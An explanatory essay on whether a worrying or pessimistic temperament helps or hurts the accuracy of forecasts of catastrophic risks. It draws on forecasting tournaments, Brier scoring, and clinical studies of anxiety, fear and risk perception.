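# Worst-case temperament and accuracy in forecasting catastrophic risks

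## What is a worst-case temperament, and what makes a forecast good?

Worst-case temperament is a lasting tendency to notice, imagine and dwell on bad outcomes. The term covers several traits that psychologists measure separately, chiefly anxiety, worry and pessimism. Some people with this temperament study catastrophic risks such as pandemics, nuclear war or the loss of control over advanced AI. There are few or no past cases of these events to count, so governments and the public rely heavily on specialists' estimates of the odds. It therefore matters in practice whether the temperament makes those estimates better or worse.

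Suppose two people have spent a year studying the same papers on the risk that an engineered pathogen will escape from a laboratory in the next ten years. One has been a worrier since childhood and puts the chance at 10%. The other rarely worries and puts it at 1%. We can't tell from the two numbers alone which deserves more trust. The worrier might say 10% about most things, or might have looked harder at this danger. How worried a person is, what probability they state and how accurate it proves are separate matters, and a frightened person may state a low number and be right.

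### Anxiety, worry, pessimism and worst-case analysis

Trait anxiety is a person's stable disposition to feel anxious across situations. Psychologists distinguish it from state anxiety, a short-lived episode with a particular trigger. Newton (2022), in *Epistemic anxiety and epistemic risk*, explains that someone high in trait anxiety has such episodes more often or about more things. The usual measure is the trait half of the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory. Respondents rate twenty statements from 1 (almost never) to 4 (almost always), so totals run from 20 to 80. *Maladaptive perfectionism can explain the inverse relationship between dispositional mindfulness and procrastination* gives two of the statements as examples, "I worry too much over something that really doesn't matter" and "I am content", which is scored in reverse.

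The trait anxiety scale also picks up depression. People with diagnosed depression score higher on it than people with anxiety disorders, and its scores correlate about equally with symptoms of depression (0.61 on average) and anxiety (0.59). *A task-invariant prior explains trial-by-trial active avoidance behaviour across gain and loss tasks* therefore treats the total score as a measure of negative feeling in general. So when a study links "trait anxiety" to gloomy estimates, low mood may explain part of the link.

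Worry is the thinking side of anxiety, the habit of going over a possible trouble again and again. Its standard measure is the Penn State Worry Questionnaire, sixteen statements that respondents rate from 1 to 5, for totals from 16 to 80. One of the sample statements in *Automaticity of Attentional Bias to Threat in High and Low Worriers* is "I have been a worrier all my life". How distinct worry is from anxiety depends on who is tested. *Development and validation of the Penn State Worry Questionnaire* (1990) found no correlation between the scores and other measures of anxiety or depression among 34 patients with generalized anxiety disorder. But *The Dual Effects of Critical Thinking Disposition on Worry* reports that among students who took a Japanese version, the scores correlated 0.72 with anxiety and 0.51 with depression.

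That last paper also describes an exercise that elicits something close to worst-case thinking. An interviewer asks what worries a person about some topic, then what worries the person about the answer, and so on. People with high worry scores keep going for more steps. A long chain shows that someone easily thinks of things that could go wrong, but not that they consider those things likely. Strictly, each added step should make the final outcome less probable, since every step has to happen.

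Dispositional pessimism is a general expectation that things will turn out badly. It is measured by the Life Orientation Test, now usually in a revised form with ten statements. Three are hopeful, three are gloomy ("If something can go wrong for me, it will"), and four are unscored filler. The University of Miami's *LOT-R (Life Orientation Test-Revised)* page gives no cutoff score for pessimism and allows researchers to total the hopeful and gloomy statements separately. Separate totals may be justified, since in *Core Self-Evaluations Mediate the Associations of Dispositional Optimism and Life Satisfaction*, a model that treated optimism and pessimism as two dimensions fitted the answers much better than a model with one. The trait is fairly stable. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Revised Life Orientation Test (LOT-R)* page, undergraduates' scores on the original test correlated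 0.79 with their scores four weeks later. But the statements mostly concern the respondent's own prospects, and a person can expect a happy life and still think civilization is fragile.

Worst-case analysis, unlike a worst-case temperament, is a working method that people can learn. An engineer can list the ways a bridge could fail and put rough odds on each without being troubled by them. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports on a tournament, sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence community, in which 743 participants made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 world events. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned some participants to "scenario training", which taught them to generate new futures, consider more possibilities, use decision trees and avoid overconfidence. Because the assignment was random, these participants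 learned the method regardless of their temperament. A professional risk analyst may well have both the temperament and the method, so a good record could be due entirely to the method.

### Scoring a probability

A single outcome rarely shows that a probability was wrong. If the pathogen escapes, the person who said 1% may still have been right, since things with a 1% chance do happen. Researchers therefore check a run of forecasts for two qualities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

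A forecaster can be well calibrated without discriminating well, or the reverse. One forecaster might answer every question with the base rate, which is how often events of that kind have happened in the past. If the future resembles the past, this person is well calibrated but has no discrimination. A worrier who ranks every danger correctly but overestimates the probability of each one discriminates well but is poorly calibrated.

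The Brier score combines the two. For a single event, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Researchers average it over many questions, and lower is better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. In the pathogen case, if the escape happens, the worrier scores 0.81 and the calm colleague 0.98. If it doesn't, they score 0.01 and 0.0001.

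Papers use different scales for the Brier score. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), written for weather forecasters, adds the squared error for "rain" to the squared error for "no rain", so scores run from 0 to 2. Mellers and colleagues use the same scale. A 75% forecast that comes true scores 0.125 on it and half that, 0.0625, on the 0-to-1 scale.

Brier wanted a score that nobody could improve by saying something other than what they believed, and a little algebra shows why this one works. Suppose the true chance of an event is p and the forecaster says q. With probability p the event happens and the score is (1 − q)²; otherwise it is q². The average is

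p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term, p(1 − p), comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, and no forecaster can avoid it. The first term, (q − p)², is the extra penalty, on average, for saying q when the true chance is p. It is zero only when the forecaster says p.

If the true chance is 1%, the worried colleague's 10% forecast adds 0.0081 to the average penalty. If the true chance is 10%, the other colleague's 1% forecast adds the same amount. They score equally well if the true chance is 5.5%. These differences are so small that it takes many resolved questions to detect them. A single danger that passes without disaster is almost no evidence of which colleague is right. Fifty comparable dangers passing without a disaster would be unsurprising if each had a 1% chance of causing one (a 61% probability), but very unlikely if each had a 10% chance (about 0.5%).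 Even this check is unavailable for a catastrophe that has never happened, so researchers have had to look for substitutes.

How much calibration and discrimination each contribute depends on how common the events are. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that one intelligence unit made between 2005 and 2011. Nearly all the forecasts' value came from discrimination, or telling one case from another. Repeating the base rate for every question would have given an average score of 0.240, where lower is better. The analysts' discrimination lowered that by 0.182 and their miscalibration raised it by 0.016, for a final average of 0.074.

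Those events were not rare, however, since a figure of 0.240 implies that about 40% or 60% of them happened. For dangers with a base rate of 1%, always forecasting the base rate scores 0.0099, so perfect discrimination could improve the score by at most that much. Adding ten percentage points to every estimate worsens the score by 0.01. So with rare events, a modest upward bias can cancel everything a forecaster gains from discrimination, at least until somebody corrects the bias.

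### Steady bias and noise

Whether anyone can correct a forecaster's errors depends on what kind they are. Suppose four dangers have true chances of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. A worrier adds ten points to every estimate and says 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. A second forecaster has no consistent bias but is equally likely to be ten points too high or too low on each question, and this time says 20%, 10%, 40% and 30%. Both are ten points off on every question, so their errors add the same 0.01 per forecast to their expected Brier scores.

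Someone who has seen several hundred of their past forecasts resolve would find that the worrier's 20% events happened 10% of the time, the 30% events 20% of the time, and so on. Subtracting ten points makes the worrier's forecasts perfect. The erratic person's errors average zero, so there is no constant to subtract. Noise throws some of those estimates too far out at both ends, so pulling them towards the middle halves the penalty in this small example. But the erratic person's ranking still puts the 10% danger above the 20% one, and nobody could tell that from the numbers afterwards.

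Mandel and Barnes applied this sort of correction to real forecasts. Their analysts were systematically underconfident rather than alarmist. Events they called fairly likely happened more often than they forecast, and events they called fairly unlikely happened less often. A formula that moved every forecast towards 0 or 1 (roughly, 75% became 90% and 25% became 10%) cut the average miscalibration from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points without changing how the forecasts ranked. They tuned the formula on the same forecasts they then scored, so the improvement would probably be somewhat smaller on new forecasts.

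Subtracting a fixed amount to correct a bias also requires the bias to be the same across risks. If a worrier adds thirty points to pandemic forecasts and none to asteroid forecasts, a checker who doesn't know this and takes ten points off everything will make the asteroid forecasts less accurate.

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, built a statistical model to separate these errors in data from the tournament that Mellers and colleagues studied. In their model, bias is a systematic tendency to put probabilities too high or too low, noise is variation unrelated to what happens, and information is how much of the relevant evidence a forecaster has picked up. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) uses the same split to compare language models trained to forecast. Satopää's team warns that separating bias from noise in forecasts of one event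 is difficult and arguably impossible, so we may not be able to tell whether the gap between the colleagues' 10% and 1% comes from bias in one or both of them or from noise.

Across many events, the model estimates that removing all noise would have cut the forecasters' Brier scores by about 50% and removing all bias by about 25%, with missing information accounting for the rest. The researchers had recoded the questions so that "yes" always meant a departure from the status quo. Such changes happened about 19% of the time, and nearly every group overestimated their likelihood. The only exception was the teams of superforecasters, generalists with an excellent record on short-run questions. Forecasters therefore usually seem to overestimate the chance of change, so a worrier's overestimates are weak evidence about the effect of worry unless they are larger than other people's.

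Bias seems harder than noise to train out of forecasters, even if it is easier to correct afterwards. Training in probabilistic reasoning reduced noise but had little effect on bias. Working in teams was the only intervention that clearly reduced bias. Satopää and colleagues suspect that bias is harder to reduce because a forecaster has to find a suitable set of past cases and estimate the base rate, which takes skill and effort.

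Averaging forecasts does not remove bias either. In a companion paper, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) found that a simple average of many forecasters works almost entirely by reducing noise. Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, but not errors that everyone shares. If ten worriers each estimate a risk ten points too high, their average is also ten points too high.

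### What the temperament might do

Whether a worst-case temperament helps or hurts therefore depends on whether we are considering a lone forecaster or someone who collects forecasts. A consistent tendency to overestimate risk hurts anyone who acts on the raw number, but it does hardly any harm to a collector who knows its size and can correct for it. To that collector, an alarmist specialist who can tell which dangers are more likely may be more useful than a level-headed one who can't.

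A worst-case temperament may only raise people's estimates of risk. Worriers would then overestimate how often dangers occur by more than other people do, without ranking the dangers any better. If the increase is consistent, it can be corrected by subtracting it from their estimates.

A more flattering possibility is that worry helps people detect danger. Newton argues that anxiety draws people's attention to something bad that might happen and moves them to guard against it. Newton cites the neurosurgeon Henry Marsh, who treats his own rising anxiety as a signal to stop cutting before he damages healthy brain tissue. On Newton's account, anxiety is fitting when the risk is real, which rules out the anxiety in generalized anxiety disorder because it attaches to everyday events that involve no risk, or to nothing in particular. But Marsh's unease draws on decades of surgery, and anxiety as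 Newton describes it makes an event seem possible without indicating how probable it is. A worrier might be the first to notice a danger and still be poor at estimating its likelihood.

Detection and bias can also occur together. Suppose half of a set of dangers have a 30% chance and half a 10% chance. A calm forecaster who can't tell them apart says 20% for all of them and loses 0.01 per forecast. A worrier who can tell them apart but adds ten points says 40% and 20%, and also loses 0.01 per forecast. Subtracting ten points from each of the worrier's forecasts would make them match the true chances, but no uniform correction could do that for the calm forecaster's.

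The temperament may also have no effect of its own on accuracy, once we account for what a person knows and how they think. Mellers and colleagues found that the more accurate forecasters had greater cognitive ability, more political knowledge and more open-minded habits of thought. In a later tournament, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021, *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*) found that intelligence consistently predicted accuracy, and that a forecaster's own record became the better predictor as results came in. If worriers happen to be better read, or to enjoy effortful thinking more (a trait psychologists call need for cognition), they could forecast well without their worry helping.

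This last possibility is hard to test because worry may be why a person read so much. If so, a researcher who compares worriers only with equally knowledgeable non-worriers would see the difference disappear, even though worry had produced it. This hardly matters to someone choosing whom to consult, who can easily test knowledge directly, but it matters a good deal to a worrier wondering whether to seek treatment.

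## Do anxious and pessimistic people overestimate bad outcomes?

Clinical psychologists generally hold that anxious people see more danger than there is. *The relationship between risk perception, anxiety and paranoia* (2024) gives a typical account, in which people with general anxiety tend to think bad events are more likely to happen to them than non-anxious people do, and expect more harm from them. Most of the studies behind this view compare anxious people's answers with calm people's. The few that compare them with the truth have more mixed results.

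### Risks to oneself and risks to other people

In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Risk Perception*, Butler and Mathews (1987) started from their earlier study, in which anxious, depressed and healthy people rated the chances of good and bad events. The anxious and depressed groups rated bad events as more likely than the healthy group did. They also rated bad events as more likely to happen to themselves than to someone else, while the healthy group gave about the same ratings for both. The groups did not differ in their ratings of good events.

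In the 1987 study, 57 Oxford undergraduates rated the likelihood of 48 events on a nine-point scale, and again four weeks later. For 31 of them, the second session was the day before a major university examination, while the other 26 had no examination coming. Half the events were good and half bad, and each came in two versions, one about the student and one about a stranger. Some events concerned the examination, and others, such as accidentally damaging a friend's tape recorder, were unrelated to it.

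Students with high trait anxiety rated bad events as more likely to happen to themselves, and good events as less likely, than students with low trait anxiety did. This held whether or not an examination was coming. Trait anxiety made little difference to how they rated a stranger's chances. The overall pattern was statistically strong, but the sample was small and no single pair of averages differed significantly.

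Temporary anxiety had a separate effect. As the examination approached, the examinees' state anxiety rose from 37 to 48.5 on the 20-to-80 scale, and they came to rate bad events of every kind as more likely than the other students did. On the last day, they rated trouble in the examination as more likely than other misfortunes. Twenty of them answered a third time, a week after the examination and before the results. Their ratings of bad events had come down again, although the risk of events unrelated to the examination had not changed.

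Trait anxiety in this study resembles a steady bias in the students' estimates. The estimates also shifted around the examination, and this shift is more like noise, which a checker could remove only by knowing how anxious each student was on the day.

### Meeting a danger and being harmed by it

"Risk" can mean the chance of encountering a danger or the chance of being harmed by it once encountered. Hengen and Alpers (2019), in *What's the Risk?*, asked about the two separately. They surveyed 630 people online, three-quarters of them women, recruited mainly through universities in German-speaking countries. In one questionnaire, respondents rated how likely they were to meet spiders and snakes in places such as forests and cellars, and to run into the everyday troubles that worriers worry about. In the other, they rated how likely bad consequences would be, such as a bite or a panic attack.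 Both used a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely).

The 221 people with a strong fear of spiders and the 320 with little fear gave similar estimates of how likely they were to meet one, and the result for snakes was the same. But fearful people rated the bad consequences higher, especially those involving the animal they feared.

The 101 people with high scores on the Penn State Worry Questionnaire were a partial exception. They expected to encounter no more spiders or snakes than other people did, but they expected more everyday troubles, by about a third of a standard deviation. They also thought those troubles were more likely to end badly. Worry scores correlated more strongly with ratings of how likely the troubles were to end badly (0.51) than with ratings of how likely people were to encounter them (0.26).

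Not all of these high ratings are mistakes. Fear of spiders correlated 0.84 with expecting to panic on meeting a spider, and people with a phobia of spiders do panic when they meet one. The ratings of bodily harm are more likely to be wrong. They correlated 0.29 with fear of spiders and 0.50 with fear of snakes, and high worriers' ratings of bodily harm did not differ from other people's.

*Stress Makes the Difference* (2021) found a similar split in social anxiety. Highly anxious people rated the consequences of social encounters as worse but the chance of having such encounters as lower. The low ratings may well have been accurate, since people who dread social encounters tend to have fewer of them. Not every study finds this split. Hengen and Alpers cite one in which people who fear blushing overestimated how likely they were to blush but did not expect worse consequences than other people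 did. In another, women with a spider phobia overestimated both the chance that a spider was in the room and the harm it would do.

Forecasts of catastrophe usually combine the chance of an initial event with the chance that it leads to disaster. Suppose two forecasters agree that an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of escaping from a laboratory in the next ten years. The calm one thinks an escape would have a 5% chance of causing a pandemic, and the worried one thinks 20%, so their overall estimates are 0.5% and 2%. Someone who sees only the overall estimates might try to settle this fourfold disagreement by counting past laboratory accidents, even though the forecasters already agree on the chance of an escape.

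If worry mostly raises the estimate of how likely an escaped pathogen is to cause a pandemic, it has most influence where there is least evidence to correct it. Laboratory accidents happen often enough to count, but pandemics from engineered pathogens have no track record. The worrier's overall estimate would also be too high by a multiple, not a fixed number of points. Suppose the worrier puts the chance of a pandemic after an escape at 20% and another forecaster puts it at 5%. With a 10% chance of escape, their overall estimates would be 2% and 0.5%, a gap of 1.5 points. With a 40% chance of escape, they would be 8% and 2%, a gap of 6 points. Correcting the worrier's estimate would mean dividing it by four in both cases.

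### Which bad events seem likelier

Anxious people do not seem to raise their estimates for every kind of bad event. White, McManus and Ehlers (2008), in *An investigation of whether patients with post-traumatic stress disorder overestimate the probability*, compared 43 patients with post-traumatic stress disorder, 29 patients with other anxiety disorders (mostly panic disorder) and 35 people from the local community who were not in treatment. Each person rated from 0 to 100 how likely various events were in the near future and how bad they would be. The events included road accidents, muggings, a friend's death, a famine in a poor country and getting caught in the rain.

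The patients with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) gave higher probabilities for traumatic events than the untreated group, though the overall difference between the three groups only just reached statistical significance. The PTSD patients averaged 37 for the kind of trauma they had already suffered and 30 for other kinds. The patients with other anxiety disorders averaged 24 for traumatic events in general. The three groups did not differ significantly on the friend's death, the famine or the rain.

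The famine result is the closest these studies come to testing judgments about a large-scale disaster. It suggests that anxious people can judge the wider world much as others do, but the evidence is weak. Groups of this size would miss a modest difference, and a famine somewhere in the world may have seemed so likely to everyone that the anxious groups had little room to give higher estimates.

After cognitive therapy, 36 of the patients with post-traumatic stress disorder answered again. Their ratings had fallen on every type of event, and their estimates for traumatic events no longer differed from those of the untreated group. The trial had no comparison group of untreated patients, so some of the fall may have come with time. The patients whose symptoms improved most also lowered their ratings most, but the improvement was more closely related to how bad they thought a trauma would be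 than to how probable they thought it was. Once White and colleagues accounted for the change in perceived severity, the change in perceived probability no longer tracked the improvement. This pattern could come from a severity effect, in which worse consequences make an event seem more probable, but it could also have other causes.

Health anxiety is also associated with higher estimates of some risks but not others. In *Hypochondriacal Patients' Appraisal of Health and Physical Risks*, Barsky and Ahern compared 56 patients with hypochondriasis, a persistent fear of having a serious illness, with 127 other patients of the same clinic. The patients with hypochondriasis gave higher estimates of their risk of developing various diseases, but not significantly higher estimates of their risk of having an accident or being a victim of crime.

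### Fear and anger after September 2001

The studies so far cannot show that anxiety causes high estimates, since people who have had bad luck might be both anxious and right to expect more of it. To find out whether feelings can change estimates, researchers have to alter people's moods and see whether their estimates shift.

In November 2001, Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues randomly assigned a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88 to feel anger, fear or sadness. *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) describes the procedure. Respondents first wrote about what made them feel their assigned emotion in the September 11 attacks. They then saw a picture and heard a recording chosen to strengthen the feeling: celebrations of the attacks for anger, a warning about anthrax and bioterrorism for fear, and a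 pregnant widow for sadness. Finally, they estimated the probability, from 0% to 100%, of eight events in the next twelve months. Five involved terrorism, and the other three were catching flu, suffering a violent crime and dying of any cause.

*Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (2003) reports that fear raised people's estimates of terrorism risk and anger lowered them. The same held for people who were already frightened or angry before the experiment. Women gave higher estimates than men, and differences in emotion explained 60 to 80% of that gap. The researchers surveyed Americans again in late 2002, and *Evolving Judgments of Terror Risks* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2005) reports that fear again raised estimates and anger lowered them, even for past risks.

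Negative feeling in general cannot explain this, because fear and anger are both unpleasant. The usual explanation is that anger makes people feel certain and in control, while fear makes them feel uncertain and unable to control events. Someone furious about reckless laboratories might therefore think a disaster less likely than someone frightened of them would.

One flaw in the design is that the fear group's recording warned of a further danger, which may itself have raised some of that group's estimates. But the warning can't explain why people who arrived frightened gave higher estimates too. ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003) also reports that frightened respondents gave higher chances of dying from causes unrelated to terrorism.

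These probabilities covered a stated period, so they can be compared with what happened. According to The Washington Post's *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (2003), respondents on average saw a 20% chance that an attack would directly affect them within a year, and a 48% chance for the "average American". If the 20% figure had been right, attacks would have directly affected more than fifty million people, but the actual number was far lower. Frightened and angry people both greatly overestimated the danger, though the angry people's estimates were less inaccurate.

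Anger made the estimates more accurate, but not necessarily because it gave anyone insight. Nearly everyone's estimate was too high, so anything that lowered the estimates would have helped. Among people who underestimated a danger, fear would have helped more, because it raises estimates.

### Higher than other people, or higher than the truth?

A similar problem affects most of the clinical research. When a paper reports that anxious people "overestimate" a risk, the word often means only that they rated it higher than a calm group did. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening, and calm people estimate 4% while anxious people estimate 9%. The anxious group's estimate is more than double the calm group's, but it is much closer to the truth.

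Calm people's risk estimates are not a reliable standard for judging anxious people's. Fischhoff and colleagues note in their 2003 paper that hundreds of studies have found people think they face less risk than the average member of their own group, which can't be true of most people for most risks. Barsky and Ahern's hypochondriacal patients rated their own risks higher than the other patients did, but both groups thought themselves safer than other people of their age and sex. On that measure, the hypochondriacal patients were less optimistic than the others but not pessimistic.

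A small questionnaire study by Nesse and Klaas in 1994 did look at the size of the risks. Patients with anxiety disorders and non-anxious people made the same mistakes, overestimating rare dangers and underestimating common ones. Hengen and Alpers describe these results as an unexpected contrast to the rest of the literature. They suspect that the questions mixed up the chance of meeting a danger with the chance of harm from it, which could have hidden a difference between the groups.

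If calm people do overestimate rare dangers and underestimate common ones, an anxious person's higher estimates would be more accurate than theirs for a common illness and less accurate for a plane crash. Catastrophes seem more like plane crashes because they are rare. But psychologists can tell that people overestimate plane crashes only by comparing the estimates with recorded crashes, and they can't do this for catastrophes that have never happened.

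A rating of 5 out of 7 also does not correspond to any particular frequency, so nobody can compute a Brier score from it. Two people who both think an event has a 5% chance may circle different numbers because one of them finds 5% alarming. These questionnaires can therefore show that anxious people feel more threatened, but not whether they would state a different probability.

### Estimates checked against what happened

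In *Exposing Worry's Deceit* (2020), LaFreniere and Newman asked 29 people with generalized anxiety disorder, a condition of persistent and wide-ranging worry, to write down their worries when prompted over ten days. The participants reviewed their worries online every night and tracked the outcomes for thirty days, and independent raters coded the records. They found that 91.4% of the predictions in those worries did not come true. The most common result for a participant was that none of their predictions came true.

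The 91.4% figure is weaker evidence of overestimation than it seems, because it is sensible to worry about many things that will probably not happen. Insuring a house against fire, for example, is reasonable even though the house will probably not burn down. But participants also estimated how likely their worries were to come true, and on average their estimates were far higher than the share that did. This is poor calibration in the strict sense, and it is the clearest evidence that people with an anxiety disorder overestimate bad outcomes.

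Even so, the study had no calm group doing the same exercise, and most forecasters overestimate the chance of change to some extent. Thirty days is also too short to capture problems that develop slowly. Some worries may not have come true because the person acted on them, as when someone who fears missing a train leaves early and catches it. Similarly, a warning about a pandemic could prompt action that prevents it, and the person who gave the warning would look like an alarmist.

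The exercise was also a treatment, and participants who found that more of their worries were untrue had fewer symptoms afterwards. *Approaching Cognitive Behavior Therapy For Generalized Anxiety Disorder From A Cognitive Process Perspective* (2019) offers one reason they hadn't learned this from ordinary life. It observes that such people do not take in harmless outcomes, as when someone worries every day about being late for work and never registers that they always arrive on time. Written records solve this problem for everyday worries like lateness, but not for catastrophes that have never happened.

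*The impact of genetic counselling about breast cancer risk* (1999) grouped women by whether their estimates of their own risk before counselling were too high, too low or about right. Women with higher trait anxiety, a lasting disposition to feel anxious, were more likely to overestimate their risk, as were older women. How anxious the women felt at the time was unrelated to their accuracy. These results concern only a disease the women had come to a clinic to discuss.

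Laboratory experiments allow a stricter test, because the researcher sets the true frequency. Hengen and Alpers summarize a long series of experiments in which people see pictures, some of them followed by an unpleasant electric shock. The shock comes equally often after every kind of picture. Yet just after watching, people who are afraid of spiders report that it came more often after spiders, and socially anxious people report that it came more often after angry faces.

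The bias seems to disappear when nobody feared the danger beforehand. Verra, Spitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Increased generalisation in trait anxiety is driven by aversive value transfer*, showed 140 adults a flower-like shape that was sometimes followed by a recorded scream. The scream came 25%, 50% or 75% of the time in different rounds, and participants then estimated its frequency. Their average estimates were 31%, 54% and 77%, slightly too high at every level. Trait anxiety made no detectable difference to these estimates.

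The difference appeared in the next stage, when participants judged new shapes, some rounder and some spikier than the original. The more anxious participants expected more screams, and the gap grew as the shapes became less like the original. To find out why, the researchers fitted two models to the answers. In one, people confuse a new shape with the old one, while in the other they can tell the shapes apart but still expect the new one to be dangerous. Higher trait anxiety went with a better fit for the second model.

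Someone judging an unprecedented catastrophe is in a similar position. They have no frequency to learn, so they have to decide how far the lessons of known disasters apply to something that only partly resembles them. An anxious person may apply those lessons more widely, and whether that is a mistake depends on the new danger. In the experiment, the unfamiliar shapes never came with a scream, but participants had no way of knowing that, so their estimates weren't wrong in the way a miscounted frequency is.

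The effect was also tiny. Trait anxiety correlated about 0.11 with the average expectation for the new shapes, so it accounts for roughly 1% of the differences between people. An effect that small would be a poor basis for discounting any one anxious expert's estimates. The study excluded anyone with a current diagnosis of mental illness, and a clinical group might show a larger effect.

Christophe and Hansenne (2021), in *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting*, tested how well people predict their own feelings. They asked 295 people to choose an event in their lives that was almost certain to happen in four weeks, and to predict on a scale of 1 to 10 how they would feel just afterwards. The researchers telephoned on the day of the event to ask how they did feel. People felt about half a point better than they had expected. Neither optimism nor neuroticism, a broad tendency towards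 negative emotions, was related to the error. Because the events were almost certain to happen, the study did not test whether pessimists misjudge the probability of events.

### Are depressed people more realistic?

Some psychologists have argued that gloomy people see the world more accurately than cheerful ones, an idea known as depressive realism. It goes back to experiments that Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson published in 1979. Students chose on each trial whether to press a button, and a green light then came on or stayed off. Afterwards they estimated how much control they had over the light. Depressed students judged this fairly accurately. Non-depressed students tended to think they had some control when they had none, if the light came on often or earned them money.

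Later work has found only a small effect. In 2012 Michael Moore and David Fresco combined 75 studies with more than 7,000 participants and found that depressed people had an average advantage in realism of 0.07 standard deviations. Both groups leaned towards optimism, the non-depressed somewhat more. Much of the apparent advantage came from studies with no objective standard for checking answers, which found 0.15, compared with 0.03 in studies that had one.

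In 2022 Amelia Dev, Don Moore and colleagues repeated the button task in a preregistered study of 246 online workers and 134 students, adding a test of overconfidence. They found no relationship between symptoms of depression and either an illusion of control or overconfidence. Even the original result would have been only indirect evidence that pessimists forecast more accurately, since it concerned control over a light and not the chance of a future event.

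Anxious and depressed people may still differ in how sure they are of their judgments. In *The problem with confidence*, Douglas, Cunningham and colleagues (2023) review research that links depression with under-confidence and low neuroticism with over-confidence, though they describe the findings on personality as mixed. In two online experiments by Marion Rouault and colleagues (2018), nearly a thousand people judged which of two boxes contained more dots and rated their confidence. Those with more symptoms of anxiety and depression were less confident but just as accurate, and their confidence ratings distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones slightly better.

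Low confidence could produce high estimates of rare disasters even without pessimism. A forecaster who doubts their own judgment will tend to avoid extreme probabilities, and so may say 5% where a more confident person with the same evidence says 1%. Researchers can distinguish this from pessimism by also asking about unlikely good events. An under-confident forecaster should give those higher probabilities too, but a pessimist should not.

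In Butler and Mathews's study, students on average rated both good and bad events in the lower half of the scale. If the anxious students had simply avoided low ratings, they would have rated both kinds of event higher. Instead, they rated bad events higher and good events lower, which looks more like pessimism. But the study used ratings of everyday events, and none of these experiments asked anxious people for probabilities as small as those that matter for catastrophes.

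### From personal dangers to global ones

Nearly all of this research concerns dangers to the person answering. The bias is weaker or absent when anxious people judge what will happen to others. Trait anxiety barely affected the Oxford students' ratings of a stranger's chances, and patients with post-traumatic stress disorder did not expect more famines. Similarly, after the attacks of September 2001, Fischhoff and colleagues found that people within 100 miles of the World Trade Center gave themselves a higher chance of being affected by terrorism than people further away did, but did not give the average American a higher chance.

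A global catastrophe, such as a pandemic that kills billions, would probably threaten the forecaster as well as other people. An anxious person might therefore give a more detached answer when asked how many people would die worldwide than when asked whether they and their family would survive. None of these studies had the same people answer both questions.

Passing moods affect estimates of a wider range of risks than trait anxiety does. Butler and Mathews describe a 1983 experiment by Johnson and Tversky in which people who read a detailed newspaper account of one person's death raised their estimates for all causes of death, including those unrelated to the story. Many specialists in catastrophic risk read such material for work, so their estimates could rise whatever their temperament.

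The bias is also strongest for whatever a person fears most. Spider phobics gave their highest harm ratings to spiders, patients with post-traumatic stress disorder to the kind of event that had injured them, and hypochondriacal patients to disease. By analogy, a biologist who dreads pandemics might overestimate only the risk of pandemics, and applying the same correction to all of the biologist's forecasts would not remove that bias. The biologist would also know more about pandemics than about other risks, so a high estimate might reflect dread, knowledge or both.

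## Does fear of severe outcomes distort probabilities, or only decisions?

A biologist who dreads pandemics might state a high probability of one to be on the safe side, rather than out of dread or knowledge, because missing a pandemic does far more harm than raising a false alarm. Such caution is often right when deciding how to act but may make the estimate worse. People decide by combining a probability with a judgment of what is at stake, and caution can affect either one.

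### When to act on a small chance

Suppose a town can spend $1 million on barriers that would completely prevent a flood costing $100 million. Call the cost of the precaution C, the loss L and the chance of a flood this year p. If the town buys the barriers, it pays C whatever happens. If it doesn't, it loses L with probability p, which is pL on average. Buying is therefore cheaper on average whenever pL is greater than C, or

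p > C/L.

For this town the threshold is 1%, so it should buy the barrier if the chance of a flood is 2%. Fifty towns like it would spend $50 million on barriers. Without them, the towns could expect one flood, costing $100 million. All fifty would be right to buy, even though about forty-nine would turn out not to need the barrier.

The threshold rises if the precaution is only partly effective. Barriers that prevent half the damage are worth buying only if the probability is above 2%. Any harm the precaution itself does adds to C, which also raises the threshold.

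People can follow the rule without thinking a flood is likely. An official who puts the chance at 2% and buys the barriers is both cautious and accurate. But an official who wrongly puts it at 20% would buy them too, so the purchase doesn't reveal what either believes. Harris (2009) points out in *Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability* that early experiments on whether stakes distort beliefs had this problem. They mostly recorded people's choices, which depend on both the probability and the stakes.

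### Why evolution would favour false alarms

Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, applies the same rule to the body's defences. In his example, an animal hears a noise that might be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories, and a lion attack would do harm equivalent to 10,000, so the animal should run whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. Nesse concludes that 99% of such flights will be normal false alarms. This holds only for noises right at the threshold. Some noises will point more clearly to a lion, so the overall share of false alarms will be lower. Like a smoke detector that goes off when someone burns toast, a well-designed defence gives many minor false alarms in order to avoid a rare disaster. Nesse counts anxiety among these defences, along with pain, cough and vomiting, and regards panic attacks as emergency responses without an emergency. Better information allows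 fewer false alarms with no loss of safety.

Error management theory, proposed by the psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss in 2000, extends the argument to beliefs. When one kind of mistake harmed our ancestors more than the opposite kind, evolution should have favoured minds that lean towards the less harmful one. Their best-known example is that men tend to overestimate women's sexual interest, supposedly because missing a chance to reproduce was worse for their male ancestors than being rejected.

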